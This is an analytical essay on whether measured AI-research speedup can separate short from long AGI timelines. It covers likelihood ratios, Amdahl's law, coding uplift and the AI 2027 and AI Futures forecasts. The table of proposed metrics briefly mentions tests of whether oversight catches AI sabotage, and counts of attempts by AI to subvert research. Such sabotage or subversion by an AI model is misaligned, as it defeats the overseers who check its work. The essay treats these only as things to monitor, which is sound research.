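# Does the measured speedup of AI research separate short from long AGI timelines?

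## What must an observation do to separate short from long AGI timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival, called timelines, run from next year to the next century. A forecast's median is the date by which it gives AGI an even chance of arriving. Short-timeline views put the median before about 2031, and long-timeline views put it after about 2035. Waiting to see which view is right is a poor plan if the short one is correct, so forecasters have looked for something they can observe now on which the two views differ.

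One observation that might separate short from long AGI timelines is the speedup of AI research, meaning how much AI already helps people make better AI. To judge whether it does, we need some idea of what evidence must do to change a forecast.

### Two forecasts, two definitions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published one of the shortest current forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

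*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes survey figures that illustrate a long forecast. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and staff directed, checked and revised it. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060.

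These are different events, because AI research is one occupation and "every task" includes all the others. Someone could accept both dates without contradiction, although forecasters with short timelines expect the first event to lead quickly to the rest. Wording alone can shift an answer by decades. When the 2023 survey asked about full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years later than its median for "every task". The survey is also three years older than the forecast, so some of the twenty-year gap between them may reflect outdated information. Still, Sarma and colleagues find that people disagree substantially even when they use the same definition and look at the same data.

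The disagreement is hard to settle because both camps expect much the same news next year. Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides of the debate over whether present methods can reach AGI expect benchmark scores (results on standard tests) to keep rising. More revenue and wider use fit a long timeline too. AI could be as common as the smartphone and very profitable in 2035, with AGI still far off. People can also agree on a score but disagree about what it means. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that AI completes ever longer tasks on benchmarks but argues, from data on use inside OpenAI and Google, that it manages far shorter ones in real work.

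### The likelihood ratio

There is a standard way to say how much an observation should move someone. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | short view) / P(observation | long view)

The odds you should give the short view after the observation are the odds you gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however striking the event.

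Suppose you give each view a 50% chance of being right. Holders of the short view give some event an 80% chance, and holders of the long view give it 70%. If it happens, the ratio of those probabilities is 80/70, or about 1.14, and your confidence in the short view rises to 53%. If the two sides had instead given the event 80% and 20%, the ratio would be 4, and your confidence would rise to 80%.

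| Chance on short view | Chance on long view | Short view if it happens | Short view if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The last column shows that a weak test can still be informative when the predicted event doesn't occur. If nearly everyone expected the event, its absence provides more evidence than its occurrence would have.

Eleven independent observations of the weaker kind would be needed to outweigh one of the stronger kind. Benchmark scores are not independent, since a single new model can raise dozens of them in a day. A reader who gave the short view a 10% probability would end at about 31% after the stronger observation, so two people who start from different probabilities can update correctly on the same news and still disagree.

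In practice, people who share a view on timelines hold it for different reasons, and the probability in the formula is an average over all of them. If a third of those with long timelines would have predicted the event anyway, it cannot count heavily against long timelines in general, even if the other two thirds thought it very unlikely.

### Four conditions for a useful observation

An observation that is to separate the two views in practice has to meet four conditions.

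1. The two views must predict different values. "AI will help AI researchers more next year" fails, because almost everybody expects it. A particular size of help by a particular date might pass.
2. The difference must appear well before AGI does. The arrival of AGI would itself settle the matter, too late to be of use. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest timelines there may be little time to gather evidence first and decide afterwards.
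3. Somebody must be able to measure the quantity, and preferably somebody outside the companies. The most informative records of AI's part in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies. Even with unusual access, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an evaluator may find that the company redacts most of the key evidence.
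4. Forecasters must have stated their predictions beforehand. Otherwise either side can absorb nearly any result. A large speedup can become "what it now takes to keep progress at its old pace", and a small one "the lull before the takeoff".

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. If two curves start from the same place and separate slowly, they are hardest to tell apart early on, when telling them apart would help most. A small early gap also makes the third condition harder to meet. Most everyday evidence fails the first condition. Growing sales, for example, appear early and in audited accounts, but forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones will both have expected them.

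### Why the speedup of AI research is a candidate

Many forecasts of short timelines rely on a feedback loop. To make a better model, people think of changes, write code, run experiments on costly chips and study the results. If AI takes over part of the coding, the same staff can run more experiments in a year, and the next model arrives sooner than it otherwise would. That model is better at coding and can perhaps plan some experiments, so it speeds up work on its successor even more. Progress accelerates if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder.

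The best-known scenario of this type is *AI 2027*, from April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of that year.

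An invented example shows why such a loop should have visible effects early. Suppose AGI would take 20 years without any help from AI. For it to arrive in five, progress must average four times that unaided pace. If the multiple rose linearly from 1 to 7, it would pass 2 within the first year, and a careful observer would almost certainly notice. A forecaster who expects AGI in 20 years with little help from AI would predict a multiple close to 1 throughout. The first two conditions require this sort of gap between predictions.

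But the same arithmetic permits a speedup of 1.2 for four years and about 15 in the fifth. An observer in the third year would see very little. So even if the loop drives the forecast, its effect must show early only if AI's help grows gradually. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for this, that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it can do so dramatically. This seems right as a default, but it does not rule out a steep rise at the end. A low early reading is therefore weaker evidence against a short timeline than a high one is for it.

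Not every forecast depends on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Someone who thinks AGI is only four years away at the unaided pace needs no speedup, and Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "scaling maximalists" who expect most of the progress to come from added computing power. At the other end, some sceptics hold that present systems lack something essential and could not invent the methods that would supply it. They could accept that AI had doubled the output of every engineer in the field without changing their date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat whether present methods suffice as the central dispute, and they place AI's share of AI research in a separate dispute about how fast capabilities improve once AI reaches human level. The measured speedup bears most directly on forecasts in which the feedback loop determines the date.

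### Who proposed watching it

In January 2025, the software engineer and writer Steve Newman argued that the speedup of AI research can help tell short timelines from long ones. He wrote out the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend and looked for where they diverge. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.

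On Newman's slow path, the gains from larger models and more training data gradually stop. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep producing impressive results, but mostly on well-defined tasks with a right answer. Agents disappoint, further breakthroughs come only every few years, and by 2035 AI has changed daily life about as much as the smartphone did. On the fast path, AI generates good training data and takes over most of the design, running and evaluation of experiments. It remains poor at setting a research agenda for a while, but it runs so many experiments that it makes discoveries anyway. Even on this path, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several strokes of luck.

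He judged that the most important question in telling the paths apart was how far AI is accelerating AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer. He therefore added signs that the public could check:

- reasoning models that prove useful well beyond mathematics and code
- agents that hold to a plan for hours in open settings such as the internet
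- spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically
- at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models

If AGI was a few years off, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

On the slow path too, the companies use AI heavily in their own work, and it doubles what the people looking for breakthroughs get done. (This need not double the pace of AI progress, since experiments also take chips and time.) So Newman could not have told which path the world was on just by learning that AI speeds up AI researchers, even by a good deal. He would have had to tell from the speedup's size and date, and he gave no comparable figure for the fast path. He chose the right quantity, but his proposal does not fully meet the fourth condition.

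Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had asked researchers about the same quantity some months earlier. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits about how they spend their time and what AI might take over within five years. All eight described coding and debugging as essential and slow. Forming hypotheses also seemed vital, but quicker. Two expected that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate at least half of their work, judging by how they said they spend their time. Two expected little automation, and the other four fell in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The researchers largely agreed that AI would master engineering first, and disagreed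 mainly about when.

Owen showed the participants test tasks then in development. In one, an AI had to swap a component of a language model for a cheaper variant, retrain the model and measure the result. In another, it had to find a timing error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight said that an AI able to do such tasks unaided would automate a substantial share of their work hours. Two objected that their real work was more open-ended, and one of them estimated that automating the first task would save hours or days in a project of several months. Guesses made with low confidence by eight people cannot establish a threshold, but the interviews suggest that AI will automate engineering before the choice of research direction, and that hours saved on tasks may overstate the effect on a whole project.

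Later proposals tried to make the quantity easier to track. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after an American database of occupations, splits the work into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are Epoch's judgements, but repeated scoring would give a trend. Sarma and colleagues proposed that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A threshold stated in advance is useful, but this one may be too low. If "half" means half of researchers' working hours, and the other half takes as long as before, output at most doubles, which is as much as Newman allowed on his slow path.

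By August 2026, the speedup had gone from an indicator to an input in a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had previously based their forecasts of when coding would be automated on the length of task that AI can complete. They had grown unhappy with that method because nobody knew what task length would correspond to a fully automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a company's software engineers. A forecast built this way has to change when someone reports a surprising speedup, and theirs changed in November, five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic.

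## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

The AI Futures Project's forecast extrapolates the output of software engineers, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is of how fast the company's models improve. These quantities can differ several-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, citing METR's findings, reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Both figures could be right, because "AI speeds up AI research" can mean at least four things.

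### Four quantities

- Task speedup is how many times faster someone does a given task with AI than without it. If finding a bug takes ten minutes instead of two hours, the task speedup is 12.
- Coding uplift, the factor by which engineers' output rises, averages over all their work, including tasks on which AI is no help.
- Research labour uplift is the same factor for all the human work in AI research, so it also counts choosing experiments and making sense of the results.
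- The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would if AI gave no help. At a multiplier of 2, a company makes two years' worth of progress in one.

Writers don't use these terms consistently. The AI Futures Project uses "coding uplift" in roughly the sense given in the list, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the term for the extra code a person produces per hour of coding. His "researcher uplift" is close to research labour uplift.

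All four compare the real world with one in which people work without AI. Experimenters can make that comparison for individual tasks by allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others, but nobody can run a second Anthropic without AI. The progress multiplier is therefore the hardest of the four to measure. It also matters most to a forecast.

### From a task to a whole job

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work go s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

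S = 1 / ((1 - p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes as a fraction of the time it took before. If 80% of the work goes 12 times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/12, or about 0.267, of the old time, so it goes 3.75 times faster overall. If the job used to take 40 hours, 32 of those hours shrink to 2 hours 40 minutes, and the other 8 remain.

Those 8 hours now make up three quarters of the job, so a faster AI adds little. If it did its part 24 times faster instead of 12, the overall speedup would rise only from 3.75 to 4.3, and even an instantaneous AI would raise it only to 5. Using AI for 90% of the work at the original 12-fold speed would help more, raising the speedup to 5.7. The limit is lower when AI does only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which one stage takes a fifth of the time and AI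 does it 20 times faster, which speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235.

If AI helps only with coding, the law applies twice, first to coding and then to research labour as a whole. Suppose AI makes 90% of coding work go 12 times faster, which gives a coding uplift of 5.7. If coding took half of everyone's time and the other half goes no faster, the research labour uplift is only 1.7.

### Adding computing power

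Experiments need chips as well as people. A common simplification is that progress is proportional to labour raised to one exponent times computing power raised to another, with the two exponents adding up to 1. If both exponents are one half, multiplying labour by 3.75 while the supply of chips stays the same multiplies progress by the square root of 3.75, or about 1.9.

| | AI speeds up 80% of all research work | AI speeds up 90% of coding and nothing else |
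|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | 12 | 12 |
| Coding uplift | not specified | 5.7 |
| Research labour uplift | 3.75 | 1.7 |
| Progress multiplier | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The 80% and the square root are both illustrative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on pacing AI development, also uses a square root in an example, but for computing, so that four times the research chips double the speed of research. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing an exponent of 0.45, which would turn 3.75 into 2.1. With shares between 60% and 90% and labour exponents between 0.4 and 0.6, the result could be anything from 1.4 to 2.8. The example starts at 12 and ends at 1.9, like the figures from Anthropic, but this match is no evidence that the 80% or the square root is right.

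A single exponent for computing also covers two different uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that computing in economic models sometimes refers to the computing power used to train an AI model and sometimes to the computing power used for experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back researchers however fast they work. How far extra labour can make up for scarce chips is disputed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists possible ways round a shortage, such as extrapolating better from small experiments.

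The supply of chips also grows for reasons unrelated to AI's help, so this growth does not belong in the progress multiplier. Kwa estimates that the supply triples each year, which on Greenblatt's weights multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6.

### Why the gain can be larger

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster. A note by METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (batches of code changes for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request.

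Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests, and AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33, which matches Amdahl's law. But the engineer still works eight hours, and can now write four documents and eight pull requests. That would take twelve hours without AI, so by this measure the speedup is 1.5. The gain in the value of the work lies somewhere between the two, and is 1.41 if value is the square root of documents times pull requests. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the speedup is 1.67 for the original work and 3 for the new work, and the gain in value is 2.24.

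In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the three always fall in this order if people divide their time to get the most value from it, and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised their assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the economists acknowledge that they simplified but maintain that their main result holds more broadly.

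In the example above, if researchers kept spending 80% of their time on the work that AI does 12 times faster, and value worked as in METR's example, research labour uplift would be 7.3 instead of 3.75, and its square root would be 2.7. Amdahl's law gives a lower bound here, and the true value may be well above it.

Whether AI research allows that much rearrangement is partly a question of fact. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half their time, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Even if AI had cut coding time to zero, they could only have doubled their other work, and therefore their code. An eightfold rise means either that people found uses for code that require less other work, or that much of the new code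 is worth little.

If the new code is as good as the old, Kwa's simplest model gives a research labour uplift of the square root of 8, about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce that much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, a speedup of about 5 is enough, but people must spend over 80% of their time coding. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 gives a progress multiplier of 1.8, and a multiplier of 2 would require an uplift of about 3.5.

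Agents can also run in parallel. If an engineer runs four agents at once on four tasks, and each task takes as long as it would have taken by hand, the task speedup is 1, but output could be up to four times higher. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that many developers now work this way, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, which is like having every researcher work several times faster, from parallel uplift, which is like having several times as many researchers. Parallel uplift is usually worth less, because a larger staff has to coordinate and may wait for the same experiments. The extra work may also be mostly routine. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in work with AI, treats agents as getting through more routine problems in the same time, while new problems still require human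 thought. On Newman's fast path, however, the large number of experiments makes up for a poor research agenda. How much parallel agents add to progress depends largely on which of these views is closer to the truth.

### Why reported gains are often too large

People who estimate their own speedup usually think about the work they do now, much of which they would never have done without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps when AI could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app now takes him minutes instead of months. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. The time saved on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. Kwa describes similar work at METR, where people have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

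Giving AI the tasks that suit it has a similar effect. Someone may translate a paragraph five times faster with a chatbot, but this does not mean that a translator's whole job would go five times faster. METR raises this objection to Tamkin and McCrory, who applied the time saved on people's actual requests to whole categories of work to estimate that AI makes the economy about 17% more productive.

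Time spent on review is also easy to leave out. Suppose AI writes in five minutes what used to take an hour, and an engineer then needs 25 minutes to check it. The writing is 12 times faster, but the whole task is only twice as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that staff surveys can miss new duties of this kind, such as reading the logs of AI agents. Surveys can also err in the other direction if people stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it.

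Counts of code can also mislead because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, he estimates a research labour uplift of around 2, though his overall guess is about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds it plausible that useful code has really increased only about 2.5-fold, which would mean an uplift of 1.6 on Kwa's simplest formula. Both start from the same Anthropic figure, and they disagree mostly about how much useful code it represents.

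Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12-fold answers from Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and speeding up an individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Why a high share implies no particular speedup

Instead of a speedup, AI companies often report the share of code that AI writes or the share of research that AI "leads". Chan and colleagues put AI's share of new code at Google at 50%. At best, such a number gives p in Amdahl's law, the fraction of the work done with AI. The overall speedup also depends on s, the speedup on that fraction, which can be 1 (no speedup) or even less (a slowdown).

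The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't determine how much AI speeds up the work. If AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be producing the same amount as before in a tenth of the time. They may instead spend as long instructing the AI and checking its code as they used to spend writing code, in which case they gain nothing. Or they may write as much as before while AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, and then the gain depends on how useful those extra lines are.

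The share of research that AI leads is even harder to interpret, because someone must decide what counts as leading. If the mix of work stays fixed, the share does imply a maximum speedup. For example, if AI led a quarter of the research and did it instantly, while the rest went at the old pace, research as a whole would go 1.33 times as fast. But the share doesn't imply a minimum speedup, because an AI that could do every task in AI research might still be too slow or expensive to speed it up. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the share of tasks that AI can do and the output it gets from a unit of computing power as separate variables.

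A share can mislead in the opposite direction when it gets close to 100%. If AI did its part of the work 100 times faster, raising that part from 95% to 100% would increase the speedup of labour from 17 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues make the same point. One remaining human activity, such as setting the direction of research, could slow down the whole process, and automating it would barely raise the measured share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some steps in AI research might stay slow because goals are ambiguous and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

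### Which quantity do the proposed metrics capture?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside groups to track. Several concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the work that AI does, so not measuring a speedup isn't a flaw in those metrics.

| Metric | Nearest of the four quantities |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of research tasks | Task speedup, if people's times on the same tasks are known |
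| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Task speedup |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | None |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | None |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Progress multiplier, if the pace without AI is known |
| 6. Staff surveys | Any of the four, depending on the question |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | None; it resembles a share |
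| 8. How researchers divide their time | None, but it helps to estimate p |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | None, but it can correct output for quality |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | None |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Research labour uplift, weakly |
| 12. How a company divides its computing power | None |
| 13. Computing power's share of research spending | None, but it bears on the weights of labour and computing |
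| 14. What AI may do without approval | None |

Trials are the most direct way to measure a task speedup, provided they record time as well as quality. They are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and which tasks the organisers choose.

Surveys are cheap and have the broadest coverage. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how much faster AI makes a particular task, how many hours a week it saves, and how much AI tools will speed up AI progress over the next six months. Answers to the last question are guesses at the progress multiplier by people who cannot observe it. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked about the change in the value of people's work, which avoids some of the trouble with Cadillac tasks. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains.

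It is hard to infer AI's effect on research productivity from staff numbers. A company that gets twice as much from each researcher might employ fewer of them, or hire more because each is worth more to it. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a growing staff isn't evidence that uplift is small.

The fifth metric comes closest to what a forecaster needs. If a given benchmark score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled, and a sustained rise in the rate of improvement would show that progress is accelerating. But the metric measures only the pace of progress, not its cause. Some improvements to algorithms also raise efficiency more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design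 at one level of computing power and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have become much better at research. Calculating the progress multiplier from the pace of progress requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which none of the 14 metrics provides.

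## What speedup do short-timeline forecasts predict, and by when?

Forecasters can predict the progress multiplier even though it is hard to measure. The most detailed attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, which gives a multiplier for most stages of its story.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, compares the leading company's research pace with what its pace would be without any model newer than 2024. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish.

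However, this speedup applies only to algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which grows at its normal pace in the scenario. If algorithms improve m times as fast and computing power grows as before, overall progress is (m + 1)/2 times as fast. The last column of the table uses this formula.

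| Date in the scenario | State of AI | Algorithmic progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Quick at well-specified coding, needs careful management | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman at coding | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, though the best humans still help | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Dominates AI research | 25 | 13 |
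| September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | 50 | 25.5 |

The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 50 in about a year and a half, with nearly all of the rise in 2027. To detect the speedup in early 2026, an outside observer would have had to notice that AI as a whole was improving 25% faster than it otherwise would. So even this very short timeline predicts a weak signal until about a year before it ends.

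The scenario's dates are also earlier than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by publication. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Progress a year or two behind the table would therefore contradict the scenario but not the team's forecasts.

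### How the authors arrived at the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as AI that does coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough that the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. They guess that coding would then go about 100 times faster. Research would speed up far less, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

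To estimate how much less, they list what a research team could do with almost unlimited coding:

- give most of the chips to one urgent project at a time, since the code for its next experiment would be ready at once (1.5 to 3 times faster)
- run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times)
- find bugs before a run, and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times)
- test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times)

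But copies of one AI would have the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Multiplying these factors gives about 5.8, but the final estimate is 5, slightly above the scenario's 4.

The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to suspect the 5 as well. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. These two methods rest on small surveys. Six AI safety researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. Eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best. Five people from leading companies imagined having 30 fast AI copies of every employee. Both calculations also include the same guess, a factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the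 level of the best researcher, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Coding, research taste and feedback

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new simulation that covers the whole path from present AI to superintelligence in three stages.

In the coding stage, AI takes over a growing share of the programming, which starts the feedback loop. Growth in chips and staff also contributes. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version dates this milestone by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

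In the next stage, AI improves its research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once writing code takes almost no effort, the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, so choosing the right ones matters more. The length of the stage depends on how good AI's taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding has sped up research. The stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher and AI can take over all of AI research.

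After that, AI improves itself without human help. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas also become harder to find. The outcome depends on the balance between these effects, which a ratio b can express: the time that one doubling of the research speedup takes, divided by the time that the doubling before it took. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

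T × (1 - b^n) / (1 - b)

In *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7, meaning each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months, and an endless series would take only 20, though progress would run into physical limits first. In the new model's median case, b is 1.2 when only taste improves, and the same ten doublings would take 13 years. More chips and better coding shorten this, and b is below 1 in 38% of the group's simulations, so a very fast final stage remains possible.

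### Why the forecast moved back

With Lifland's input estimates, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 if task lengths grew at a steadier rate. The new model predicted December 2031, three to five years later. The AI Futures Project says the biggest reason is that AI speeds up research less in the new model before coding is fully automated, and attributes about two of the five years to this change.

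The older model overstated this effect in two ways. First, it assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as though discoveries never became harder. Second, it overestimated the speedup from AI that was not yet a superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway to that level would provide half of the eventual speedup on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.2 if the eventual speedup was 5. The new model gives lower values at the halfway point, and about half of the difference comes from correcting a programming error.

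The other three years came from making the model account for the computing power used in experiments, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and changing other estimates, mostly about task length. The group writes that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. But if assuming a lower speedup can move a forecast by two years, a good measurement of the speedup should be able to move it too.

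Kokotajlo similarly wrote at the time that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than task length if someone had done a good study of uplift every six months for the previous few years. Nobody had, so the group's August 2026 forecast had to rely on rougher evidence.

### The uplift model

Call present coding uplift u. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so u - 1 is the extra output that AI provides. In the simple version of its August model, the AI Futures Project assumes that this extra output doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches U, the level of an Automated Coder. If each doubling takes d months, then

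months needed = d × log2((U - 1) / (u - 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. The extra output (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Uplift would pass 2.7 in December 2026, 5 in June 2027 and 10 in December 2027.

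Other inputs give very different dates. The table keeps the target at 20 and counts from August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months (mid-2028) | 33 months (spring 2029) | 79 months (early 2033) |
| 2 | 15 months (late 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) | 51 months (late 2030) |
| 4 | 9 months (spring 2027) | 13 months (autumn 2027) | 32 months (spring 2029) |

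The growth rate of the uplift matters at least as much as its current level. An uplift of 4 that grows slowly reaches the target after 32 months, hardly sooner than an uplift of 1.2 with a doubling time of 5 months. Even an uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, would lead to an Automated Coder in 2030 with that doubling time. If the uplift is now 2, his median estimate, the doubling time would have to be about two years to push the date beyond 2035. So measuring the current uplift is not enough to establish or refute a short timeline.

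The choice of target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 would delay Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months. An Automated Coder's uplift is 32 in the median case of the group's full model. Kokotajlo chose 20 because that model doesn't account for the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

The growth rate is much harder to measure than the level. Suppose uplift is 2 today and was 1.5 six months ago. The extra output has doubled once, so the doubling time d is 6 months. If the earlier reading should have been 1.3, d is 3.5 months, and if it should have been 1.7, d is almost 12 months. An error of 0.2 in either direction in the earlier estimate can therefore put the Automated Coder anywhere from 15 to 50 months away.

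If the amount of uplift above 1 doubles every 5 months, an uplift of 2 would grow to 3.3 after six months and 6.3 after a year. If it doubles every 12 months, the uplift would reach 2.4 after six months and 3 after a year. Current estimates of uplift on a single date range from barely above 1 to 4, so six months would probably not be enough to tell the two paths apart, although a year might be.

### Inputs and weak points

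Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 is a judgement based on conflicting evidence. METR's developer trial found little speedup, though METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

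The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so that u - 1 doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned an unusually strong model, however, so the group calculated when an ordinary model would have reached that level, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both sense that growth is slower. Extrapolating his medians backwards gives an uplift of about 1.2 in September 2025, close to the first survey's 1.25, but only 1.6 in April 2026, so he is in effect heavily discounting the second survey's 4.

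The group concedes that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their own speedup, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been growing. If people always report double the true extra output, the doubling time is still correct. But some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different people and different averages. The figure of 1.25 is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, whereas the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey.

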